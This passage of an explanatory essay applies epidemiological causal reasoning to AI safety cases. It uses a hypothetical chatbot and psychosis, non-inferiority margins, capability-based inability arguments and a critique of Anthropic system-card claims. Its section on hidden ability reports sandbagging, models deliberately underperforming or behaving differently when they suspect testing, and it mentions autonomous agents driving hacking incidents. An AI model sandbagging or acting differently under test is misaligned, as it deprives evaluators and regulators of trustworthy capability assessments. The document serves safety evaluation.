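| Temporality | Does a diet lead to a disease, or the early disease to the diet? | Essential |
| Dose-response | Deaths rose with the number of cigarettes a day | Unreliable, and the direction may reverse |
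| Plausibility | Nobody could explain why chimney sweeps got cancer | Poor, because it is too easy to satisfy |
| Coherence | Smoking and lung cancer had both increased over a generation | Poor for small effects |
| Experiment | Does the disease become rarer when people stop smoking? | Good |
| Analogy | After thalidomide, slighter evidence against a similar drug would be enough | Poor, because the best analogy, social media, is itself disputed |

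Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints was indispensable. Doll makes an exception for temporality, because a cause has to come before its effect. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes teachers and researchers for presenting the nine as a checklist anyway, with no method for deciding when to tick a box or how to interpret the total. A developer's critic who writes that "M meets six of Hill's criteria" has therefore proved little, since confounding could produce all six. Hill's test was whether any other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect, so a viewpoint helps only if the other explanations would predict something different.

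### Which viewpoints work for AI harms

The link between smoking and lung cancer was so strong that a hidden cause would have been hard to miss. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people and found at least moderate depressive symptoms in 32.0% of daily AI users and 25.9% of everyone else. The ratio is 1.24, with an E-value of about 1.8, so the distress in the earlier example would be more than strong enough to explain the difference. Hill warned against dismissing a cause because its association is slight, noting that few people who carry the bacterium that causes meningitis fall ill. But in such cases, other evidence has to rule out the confounders.

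A dose-response relationship was some of the best evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Yearly lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors rose from 0.07 among non-smokers to 0.57, 1.39 and 2.27 as daily smoking increased. Depression scores show no such steady rise with AI use. On the 27-point depression scale that Perlis and colleagues used, daily AI users scored 1.08 points higher than non-users, while people who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The confidence intervals overlap too much to show whether the true effect rises or falls between these groups. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI. Students who used it to search for information had fewer symptoms, and those who used it for writing help or companionship had slightly more.

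A chatbot's effect could also change direction as use increases. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 non-users have a crisis each year, compared with 8 in 10,000 light users and 14 in 10,000 heavy users, and that M causes these differences. If 80% of users are light users, the average risk among users is 9.2 in 10,000, so M looks protective overall even though it raises heavy users' risk by 40%. A steady rise in risk with use would not prove that M causes harm either, because the most distressed people may talk to M the most. Investigators can avoid that problem by randomising the dose, as in the trial of chatbot warmth.

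Specificity is weaker still. The 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* link chatbots to delusions, dependence, social withdrawal and worse academic performance, all of which have many other causes. Hill cautioned against relying on specificity, because milk can spread diseases as different as diphtheria and typhoid. Perlis and colleagues found a more specific pattern, in which depression was associated with personal use of AI but not with use for work or school. Confounding could also produce this pattern if depressed people turn to AI for company.

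Consistency is a different problem, because a chatbot may change within months, whereas a cigarette in 1960 was much like one in 1950. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of an American medical centre from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients in whom chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis. Staff recorded 24 of these cases after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with the roughly 16 expected if cases had been spread evenly over the period. GPT-4o's flattery could explain the excess, but so could growing use or greater alertness among staff. Bergson and colleagues also cite simulations in which a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. A future study that finds no harm from newer models could therefore be correct without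 showing that GPT-4o was safe.

One of Hill's examples suggests how investigators could use such changes. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of about 1,000 workers and pensioners at a nickel refinery in South Wales died of lung cancer, when one death would have been expected at national rates. Another 11 died of nasal sinus cancer, when fewer than one death would have been expected. The refinery had changed its operations in 1923, and workers who first joined after that year developed no nasal cancers and had no increased risk of lung cancer. Hill considered this proof of a hazard, although nobody had identified the agent responsible or found a similar refinery to study. Investigators could likewise compare people who first used M just before an update with people who started just after it. The comparison would be misleading if the update attracted a different kind of user.

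Showing that exposure came before harm (temporality) is as important for chatbots as for cigarettes, but harder. Most of Doll and Hill's patients had started smoking some 40 years before they fell ill, so Fisher's suggestion that early cancer made people smoke was unconvincing. A chatbot user may go from first use to crisis in weeks, and may have had mild symptoms throughout. In Bergson and colleagues' study, raters judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and set off new symptoms in 3 who had previously been healthy. The records therefore better support the claim that chatbots worsen psychosis than the claim that they start it.

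Hill did not require a plausible mechanism, because the science of the day may be too limited to supply one. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on a ship's vermin, which do spread it. With chatbots, plausible mechanisms are too easy to find. A chatbot's flattery might entrench a man's delusion, but its patient conversation might calm him, so plausibility supports a claim of benefit about as well as a claim of harm.

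### Graded verdicts from a panel

Expert panels often have to state a verdict in words a regulator can use. The US Institute of Medicine's 2011 report on vaccine safety, *Adverse Effects of Vaccines*, considered 158 pairings of a vaccine with a possible harm and gave each one of four verdicts. The evidence "convincingly supports" a causal relationship for 14 pairings and "favors acceptance" of one for 4. It "favors rejection" for 5, including the pairing of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with autism. For the other 135, the committee called the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal relationship.

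A safety case also needs to distinguish inadequate evidence about a harm from evidence against it. A board that reads only that "no causal link has been established" can't tell which of the two was found.

The committee rated studies of groups separately from evidence of mechanism. Strong evidence of mechanism could establish a causal relationship by itself, for example when laboratory tests found the vaccine's own strain of virus in a sick patient. The committee needed good studies of groups to favour rejecting a causal relationship. By the same rule, a few cases with complete chat logs might show that M can cause delusions, but no collection of harmless transcripts could show that it doesn't.

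The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies substances and activities as carcinogenic to humans, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic or not classifiable. These groups reflect how strong the evidence is, not how large the risk is, so processed meat is in the same group as tobacco smoking. A board could not tell from a similar label for M how many people M hurts. IARC also had a group for agents that are probably not carcinogenic, but it placed only one chemical there and abolished the group in 2019.

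A panel's verdict also depends on the scale it uses to weigh evidence. *Applying the Bradford Hill Criteria for Causation to Repetitive Head Impacts* criticises the Concussion in Sport Group, an expert panel that does not recognise repeated blows to the head as a cause of chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a degenerative brain disease. The panel had used a scale designed for clinical decisions. Such scales usually give most weight to randomised trials, but no investigator can assign people to years of head injuries. A panel that used such a scale for chatbots and psychosis would probably call the link unproven even if it was real. By contrast, Doll notes that IARC first classified arsenic, alcohol and wood dust as causes of human cancer on epidemiological evidence alone.

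### Triangulation

Researchers who triangulate look for studies with different biases, preferably ones that push the result in opposite directions. The epidemiologists Debbie Lawlor, Kate Tilling and George Davey Smith set out the method in 2016, but Hill had already explained why repeating one kind of study is not enough. In his example, investigators compare how many patients report a recent domestic crisis among those awaiting surgery for a burst ulcer and those awaiting a hernia operation. A man whose wife has just left him may well postpone a hernia operation, but he can't delay surgery for a burst ulcer. So the ulcer patients will report more crises even if crises don't cause ulcers, and every hospital that repeats the study will get the same false result.

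For M, comparing users with non-users probably exaggerates the harm, because distressed people seek out chatbots, while studying a ban probably understates it, because some users get around the ban. If the comparison finds 3 extra admissions per 10,000 users and the ban study finds 1, the true figure probably lies between them, apart from random error. If the ban study finds none, confounding may explain the other result, or evasion may have hidden a real effect. A third study that avoided both problems would then be more useful than a repeat of either design.

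Research on chatbots and loneliness shows how hard it is to weigh different kinds of evidence together. The Replika study found a relative increase in language about loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than others, but that among these users, those who depended on it more were lonelier. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised less with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

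The true effect may not lie between these results, because nobody knows which way the Guangzhou study is biased. If lonely people are more likely to seek company from AI, the study understates any benefit, but if people with more active lives try new technology first, it may show a benefit that doesn't exist. The three studies also covered different products, populations and outcomes, so their results could all be correct.

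### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both evidence that the cause changes how often the effect occurs and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Each kind of evidence can make up for a weakness in the other. A statistical association may be due to a confounder, and a mechanism may be counteracted by another one, as with some heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

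Critics reply that people have often established causes without knowing the mechanism. John Snow traced cholera to polluted water about 30 years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium, and Hill thought the delay did not really weaken Snow's case. When Doll and Hill published their 1950 study, arsenic was the only accepted carcinogen in tobacco smoke, and the evidence that it caused lung cancer was inconclusive. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, cites the same history in proposing that institutions monitor patterns in AI advice without understanding the models' internal workings.

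Defenders of Russo and Williamson answer that investigators need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not a description of it, and that very strong statistics can provide that evidence. This answer fits the history, but it leaves the requirement with little content, because investigators who have ruled out chance, bias and confounding have already shown that some mechanism exists. Hill's position is more useful for a safety case. He held that laboratory evidence can greatly strengthen a causal hypothesis, but that its absence can't cancel what investigators have observed in people. Laboratory evidence is most valuable when the statistics are weak, as they are for chatbots and psychiatric crises.

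### Turning evidence into a probability

A board may want to know how likely it is that M causes harm. Bayes' rule gives an answer if someone can judge how much more likely each result would be if M caused harm than if it didn't. This number is the likelihood ratio, L, and the odds after three independent studies are:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Suppose the board starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and then considers three studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the studies are independent, the odds become 27 to 4, or 87%. If they use the same hospital records and share the same bias, they might together multiply the odds by only 4, which gives odds of 1 to 1, or 50%.

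A shared bias limits what any number of similar studies can show. Suppose there is a one in four chance that distress among users would make all these studies find harm even if M were harmless. Even if the studies were certain to find harm when M causes it, their combined likelihood ratio would be at most 1 / 0.25, or 4. Ten more studies of the same records would leave the board's probability at 50%. One study without that bias, with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise it to 75%.

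Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, include a formula that measures how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to the first, E₁, in support of a claim, C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The gain is largest when the second result would be surprising unless the claim were true. In the example, the first study raises the board's confidence from 20% to 43%. If an independent second study has a 60% chance of finding harm if M causes it and a 20% chance if M doesn't, a finding of harm raises confidence to 69%. But if the second team reanalyses the same records, those chances might be 95% and 85%, because the new analysis would probably agree with the old one either way. A finding of harm would then raise confidence only to 46%.

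These calculations depend on judgements about the starting probability and the likelihood ratios. A sceptic who started at 5% instead of 20% would reach 59% after three independent studies, rather than 87%. If each study had a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3, the board would reach 67%, and with a ratio of 5 it would reach 97%. A safety case should therefore give a range of starting probabilities and likelihood ratios, and list any studies that share data, methods or funding.

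### Confidence in a whole safety case

Safety engineers have tried to calculate confidence in complete arguments. Barrett and colleagues applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to part of a hypothetical safety case for cyberattacks, with the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. In this method, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, authors check an argument's logic and look for defeaters before they attach any probabilities.

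This claim requires the developer to detect the attack within a day, update the safety case within five days and shut the system down within one more day. Barrett and colleagues gave these steps illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying them gives 43%, and doubts about four linking assumptions reduce this to 20%. Another method, the sum of doubts, adds up the chances that each part is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the result is below zero, so they round it up to zero.

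Barrett and colleagues then calculated that, to have 95% confidence in this claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They think this would be extremely difficult. A complete safety case has many more parts, and 95% may not be enough for a severe harm.

Multiplying probabilities assumes that the parts of an argument are independent. In the argument tree for M, five necessary branches with a 90% chance each gave 59%. If all five were likely to be right or wrong together, the figure could be as high as 90%. The five 10% doubts add up to 50%, so the figure can't be lower than 50%, however the branches are related. Dependence can therefore raise confidence in an argument whose parts must all be true, although it lowers the value of several studies that support the same claim.

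Both methods also penalise thoroughness. If M's developer deleted the branch about whether the study applies to the deployed version, the calculated confidence would rise from 59% to 66%, even though the argument would be worse. Assurance 2.0 lets authors correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such corrections are subjective and make cases harder to compare.

According to Barrett and colleagues, the safety researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence and concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them for critical systems. Proponents had mostly illustrated their formulas with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases, and some formulas gave implausible results. In another study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of quantitative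 methods and only one had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid these problems because it calculates probabilities cautiously, and only for arguments that have already passed a logical check. This may prevent some implausible results, but it doesn't answer the complaint about testing, because nobody has shown that claims with a calculated confidence of 95% are true 95% of the time. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single number can express confidence in a safety case, and they recommend probabilities mainly for less critical systems.

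The numbers are more useful for finding weak points. In the cyberattack example, raising confidence in detection from 60% to 90% would increase the overall figure from 20% to 30%. Being certain that the safety case would be updated would increase it only to 22%. The developer should therefore work on detection first, even if the 20% figure itself isn't credible.

### How costs and the burden of proof set the standard

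Doll thought epidemiology alone could sometimes provide proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a board doesn't always need such strong proof. Hill would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because little would be lost if the suspicion proved wrong. He would have wanted fair evidence before replacing a suspect industrial oil, and very strong evidence before making people give up a fuel or food they liked. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* also accepts that a regulator may ban an unimportant food additive without concluding that it causes disease.

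A board can calculate the required confidence from the costs of the two possible errors. Acting is worthwhile when the probability that M causes harm exceeds:

loss from acting if M is harmless / (that loss + net benefit of acting if M is harmful)

The table applies this to three measures, with invented costs in the same units.

| Measure | Loss if M is harmless | Net benefit if M is harmful | Confidence required |
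| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn users | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Limit daily use | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Withdraw M | 30 | 20 | 60% |

At the board's starting probability of 20%, only the warning is worthwhile. At 50%, a daily limit has the highest expected benefit, and at 87% withdrawal does. What the board should do therefore depends on whether the three studies are independent. Anyone who does nothing because the verdict is "not proven" will miss the benefits of a warning or a daily limit.

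A developer would often require a higher probability of harm before withdrawing M than the public would, because the two would lose different amounts from a wrong decision. Suppose that withdrawing a harmless M would cost the developer 18 units in revenue, and that keeping a harmful M on sale would leave it only 2 units worse off after lawsuits. The developer would then withdraw M only if the probability of harm were above 90%, so 87% would not be enough. Hill thought that scientists should judge the evidence without regard to the consequences of the answer. A safety case can do this by estimating the probability of harm separately from the losses, and letting someone other than the developer set the threshold.

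For catastrophic harms, the confidence required for release can be higher than any available evidence can support. If releasing a dangerous model would be 999 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the board should release the model only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the model is safe. Each part of a seven-part argument would then need about 99.99% confidence. No panel can reliably distinguish 99.9% from 99% using case reports, benchmarks and expert judgement. The board would do better to reduce the harm an error would cause. For example, it could release the model to a small group first, if a small release would limit that kind of harm.

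When the evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof decides the outcome. If M is 50% likely to cause harm, it stays on sale when critics have to show that it probably causes harm, and comes off the market when the developer has to show that it probably doesn't. The burden also affects how much evidence there will be. If critics bear the burden, the developer has a reason not to study the usage logs that only it holds, because a study could only hurt its position. If the developer bears the burden, as in a safety case, it has to produce evidence before it can sell M, although it will still prefer studies that are likely to find no harm.

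## Arguing that a model does not cause a harm

Before releasing a model, a developer usually has to argue that it does not cause some harm. The developer can compare people who use the model with people who don't, and show that any added risk is too small to matter. The developer can also argue that the model lacks an ability that the harm requires. Both arguments are harder to make than they seem, because a developer who searches carelessly may also find no evidence of harm.

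### Why a non-significant result is not enough

Suppose investigators follow two million users of M and two million non-users for a year. Hospitals admit 720 users and 600 non-users for psychosis, or 36 and 30 per 100,000 people. The crude risk ratio is 1.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.08 to 1.34. Adjusting for age, sex and earlier psychiatric treatment lowers the ratio to 1.08, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.20.

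That interval includes 1, so the adjusted result is not statistically significant (P is about 0.16). The developer could truthfully announce that the study found no significant link between M and psychosis. But the test only measures how surprising the data would be if M had no effect. They would not be very surprising then, and they would be even less surprising if M raised the risk by 15%. If the true effect were at the top of the interval, M would cause 6 extra admissions per 100,000 users, or 120 a year among the two million.

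Relying on non-significance also gives developers a reason to run small studies. With a tenth as many people and the same rates, there would be 72 admissions among users and 60 among non-users. The crude interval would run from 0.85 to 1.69, so the developer could report "no significant difference" without adjusting for anything.

### A margin fixed in advance

To defend a claim of no harm, the developer has to reverse the test. The starting assumption becomes that M adds at least as much risk as the margin allows, and the data have to overturn it:

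starting assumption: R1 − R0 ≥ margin

claim: R1 − R0 < margin

The claim passes if the whole 95% interval for the added risk lies below the margin. If M's true effect were exactly as large as the margin, the claim would wrongly pass in only 2.5% of unbiased studies. A small study now makes it harder for the developer to pass, because its wide interval will probably extend past the margin.

A non-inferiority test checks whether any increase in harm from a model is below a set limit. An equivalence test also sets a limit in the other direction. For most generic drugs, for example, regulators require the 90% confidence interval for absorption to lie between 80% and 125% of the original drug's. A safety case needs only the upper limit, because a reduction in harm, such as a chatbot preventing psychosis, is not a safety problem.

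In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration set margins of this kind for new diabetes drugs, after researchers linked the drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. Makers had to show that the upper limit for the cardiovascular risk ratio was below 1.8 before approval, and eventually below 1.3. The looser margin let drugs reach patients without very large trials, and the tighter one made companies keep collecting data. A regulator could similarly set a loose margin for a chatbot's limited release and a tighter one for its general release.

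Choosing the margin means judging how many extra admissions M's benefits justify, which no statistical formula can determine. With two million users, a margin of 5 extra admissions per 100,000 allows 100 extra admissions a year, and a margin of 7.5 allows 150. Preferably, someone other than the developer makes this judgment. They have to choose the margin and record it with a date before anyone sees the results, because a developer who already knows that the upper limit is 6 can find reasons to choose 7.5.

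### The rule of three and the size of studies

When a study finds no cases of harm at all, the upper limit is easy to calculate. If each person's risk is p, the chance that all n people escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with finding no cases:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of 1,500 people in a year-long trial has a psychiatric crisis, the yearly risk could still be as high as 1 in 500, which is 20 times the background rate of 1 in 10,000 used in earlier examples. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take a year-long trial of 30,000 people with no crises. The same method would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe to support the illustrative objective in Buhl and colleagues, which is less than one catastrophe in ten million years.

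The rule assumes that investigators would have seen any case that occurred. If they miss half of cases, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also gives a limit on the total risk, not on the risk that M adds, so it suits harms that rarely occur without M. Among 30,000 people, about 9 will be admitted to hospital with psychosis each year whether or not they use M, so if a study of that size reports no admissions, the investigators probably missed them.

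For harms with a background rate, investigators need enough cases in both groups to separate no effect from an effect as large as the margin. If m is the margin expressed as a risk ratio, an 80% chance of passing a harmless model takes roughly this many cases in each group:

cases = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln m)² ≈ 15.7 / (ln m)²

The table applies the formula to psychosis admissions, with a background rate of 30 per 100,000.

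| Margin, extra admissions per 100,000 | Margin as a ratio | Admissions needed in each group | Person-years in each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 | 1.25 | 315 | 1.1 million |
| 5 | 1.17 | 661 | 2.2 million |
| 2.5 | 1.08 | 2,450 | 8.2 million |
| 1 | 1.03 | 14,600 | 49 million |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the required size of the study. Studies of rarer harms need far more people, though they need fewer cases when the margin is a large multiple of the background rate. If a harm affects 1 person in a million each year, ruling out a doubling takes about 33 cases, and therefore 33 million person-years, in each group. Few studies of AI are close to this size. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had an upper limit of 2.62, so it could not rule out a doubling of novices' success.

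### The result for M

To compare the psychosis study with its margin, the investigators multiply the non-users' rate of 30 per 100,000 by each adjusted ratio and subtract 30. For simplicity, they treat this rate as exact.

| | Risk ratio | Extra admissions per 100,000 users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower limit | 0.97 | −0.9 |
| Best estimate | 1.08 | 2.4 |
| Upper limit | 1.20 | 6.0 |

The claim fails with a margin of 5, because the interval's upper limit is 6, but passes with a margin of 7.5. Failing the stricter margin means that this study can't support a promise of fewer than 5 extra admissions per 100,000. It doesn't show that M is harmful, since the interval also includes zero. The developer can collect more data, make a weaker promise or change the product.

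Before accepting the pass at 7.5, a reviewer should ask whether the study could have detected harm from anything. One way to check is to use a positive control, an exposure that doctors already know causes the outcome. High doses of corticosteroids can cause psychosis, so the same hospital records should show more admissions among people who have just started taking them. If they don't, the records are probably too poor to reveal an effect of M either. A positive control can't show whether M's users were healthier than non-users to begin with.

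### How a weak confounder can overturn the result

An unmeasured difference between the groups threatens the pass if it makes users look healthier than they would otherwise be. Suppose non-users are more likely to be isolated and out of work, in ways that the records don't capture. Let this disadvantage be 1.25 times as common among non-users as among users, and let it multiply the risk of psychosis by 1.25. By the bounding-factor formula given earlier, it could hide a true ratio up to 1.04 times as high as the observed one:

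1.25 × 1.25 / (1.25 + 1.25 − 1) = 1.04

Multiplying the upper limit of 1.20 by this factor gives 1.25, or 7.5 extra admissions per 100,000. The interval is no longer entirely below the margin, so the claim fails.

A weaker confounder could not overturn the result, and one of this strength would do so only in the worst case, where all the non-users and 80% of the users are disadvantaged. If half the non-users and 40% of the users were disadvantaged, the upper limit would rise only to 1.23, or 6.8 extra admissions, and the claim would still hold. But stronger confounders are easy to imagine. Suppose 10% of non-users and 6% of users smoke cannabis heavily, and that heavy use triples the risk of psychosis. The upper limit then rises to about 1.29, or 8.6 extra admissions. Hospital records contain little information about cannabis use among people who were never admitted, so the investigators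 might be unable to adjust for it.

A claim of harm can withstand much more confounding than a claim of no harm. If users had three times the risk of non-users, a confounder would have to be more than five times as common among users, and multiply the risk more than fivefold, to fully explain the difference. A claim of no harm fails once confounding could raise the upper confidence limit to the margin, and the gap between the two is usually narrow.

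More data would reduce random error but not confounding. Even if an enormous study found a ratio of exactly 1.00 with no random error, a confounder with ratios of 1.8 could still overturn a claim that used a margin of 1.25. To withstand a confounder with ratios of 2, the upper limit would have to be below 0.94. Users would then have to appear healthier than non-users, and many readers would suspect that this result was itself due to confounding.

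Observational data alone will therefore rarely support a claim that a chatbot adds little or no risk of a serious harm. A developer with tens of millions of users could instead run a randomised trial, for example by giving people on a waiting list a new feature in random order. Randomising would remove the confounding, and a developer that large could enrol the two million people per group that the margin of 5 requires. The trial would measure the feature's effect only during the wait, so it couldn't show what happens after years of use.

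### Arguing from what a model cannot do

Before a model's release, a developer has no users to study, and attacks on power grids may always be too rare to study. The developer can instead argue that the model lacks a capability the harm depends on. If an attacker needs help that M can't give, the outcome is the same with and without M, so Y(1) equals Y(0) and no comparison group is necessary. This argument works only for harms that require a scarce skill, which excludes psychosis, because a model needs no special skill to agree with a deluded user.

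*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument for cyberattacks in the Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation. The right-hand column below lists what must be true for each step to hold.

| Step | Example in the template | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top claim | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Someone has already decided how much risk is acceptable |
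| Risk model | It helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure | The list includes the easiest routes to serious harm |
| Proxy task | Exercises in which the solver must find a hidden string in a computer system | Failing the exercises predicts failing at the real thing |
| Evaluation result | The model scores no higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice" | The testers got the model's best performance |

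In this template, a risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. "Uplift" means raising a non-expert to the level of an apprentice, the next kind of attacker up, so the developer has to know how well both score without the AI model. Goemans and colleagues would ideally measure these scores in experiments.

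The template treats new kinds of attack separately, because nobody can list them in advance. It accepts that the model might enable such an attack and relies on the developer to limit the damage through the detection and shutdown steps described in the last section, so this part is not strictly an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters: harm may spread faster than the developer can react, especially if others have copied an open model, and the developer has strong financial reasons not to shut a product down.

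### Hidden ability and missing pathways

Testers can underestimate what a model can do if they don't try hard enough. With better prompts, access to tools, or additional training on similar tasks, the same model may do much better, and an attacker has months to discover how. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an inability argument includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. The developer has to write a new safety case once either the year or the training allowance is used up. The buffer depends on the developer's forecast of those improvements, which a reviewer can challenge.

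The rule of three also applies to capability tests. If a model fails all 40 exercises in a set, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be about 7%. At that rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence of inability when failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker.

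A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that current models could do this. They suggest checking for it by fine-tuning the model on good solutions, which should bring out hidden skills, though poor solutions may not. The concern has since become more practical. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models did. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily fail it on purpose, but Anthropic accepts that such suspicion makes behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

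Missing pathways are harder to fix than hidden ability. The template assumes that attacks that are easy for people are also easy for models, but a model may fail a beginner's exercise and still do something that experts find tedious or slow. The template also measures skill but not the number of attacks. Suppose 100 apprentices each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time, for a total of 50 successful attacks. If M automates the routine work so that each apprentice can make 100 attempts at the same success rate, there will be 500. M still passes the template because it has not made anyone more skilled.

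Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and another: the template covers models that assist human attackers but has no branch for models that attack on their own. They called that possibility speculative in 2024. In November 2026, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* referred to several high-profile hacking incidents that autonomous AI agents had driven earlier that year.

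Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, so its developer cannot argue that it is unable to find them. The developer has to argue instead that safeguards keep attackers from using this ability, which requires different evidence.

### Claims of no effect in Anthropic's system cards

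A developer reports how it tested a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, includes a claim about weapons and a claim about the speed of Anthropic's own research. Faster research is an intermediate outcome rather than a harm in itself, but it may bring dangerous abilities before anyone has safeguards for them. The table reconstructs both arguments in the form a safety case would use.

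| | Weapons | Research speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Opus 5.5 has not reached the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons | AI has not caused a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development |
| Argument | It is much like Mythos 5.1 and shares several weaknesses that had ruled that model out | Internal measures show no such doubling, and the model is far from replacing research staff |
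| Evidence | A portfolio of evaluations | Internal measures, and external tests "consistent with" the conclusion |
| Unstated step | Similar results on the tests mean similar usefulness to a weapons team | The measures would have revealed a doubling if there had been one |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a model reaches the weapons threshold, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training. Anthropic says it can't be fully confident whether its models have reached CB-1, so it treats them as if they had and applies safeguards. This is the right way to handle doubt about a claim of no harm, because the doubt counts against the developer.

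Anthropic argues by comparison that neither model has crossed the CB-2 threshold. In the July card, it concludes that Opus 5 is below the threshold because it is weaker in this field than Mythos 5, and in the September card it compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. Such an argument is only as good as the assessment of the older model. Anthropic also says that it may skip demanding tests such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. This saves effort, but modest differences between successive models can add up to a large one, as with the eight releases in the earlier example of a moving comparator.

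Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents these newer models as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. In the new system card, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic again concludes that the model is below CB-2. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

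thezvi agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, the claim lacks a margin. A reader can see that 15 days is more than 8.4, but can't tell whether the limit is 20 days or 200, or whether Anthropic would have chosen the same limit before seeing the results. If the company had written down in advance that, say, a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing the threshold, a score of 3 would be much better evidence.

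The claim about research speed has a margin, a factor of two. But saying that internal measures "do not show" a doubling only reports a non-significant result. To support the claim that the speed-up is below two, the whole interval estimate must be below two. The external tests can't supply this evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days and wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

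Better evidence appeared six weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the nonprofit examined internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports. The system card for Mythos 5.2 gives 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, according to thezvi. The figure was 2 or more in 32 of 100 re-estimates.

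Both intervals include 2, so the data don't show whether progress has doubled. Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration caused by AI, which helps its case somewhat. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Applying this share to the extra 0.88 gives a factor of about 1.7, and applying it to the extra at the upper limit gives 2.0. Even if the 80% is exactly right, the data therefore narrowly fail to rule out that AI has doubled progress, and METR considers that figure very uncertain.

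The before-and-after comparison is an interrupted time series, so its result depends on the earlier trend. METR points out that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. The benchmarks also favour tasks with easily checked results, and AI may have sped those up most. These are reasons to doubt that the pace has doubled, but they can't prove it hasn't.

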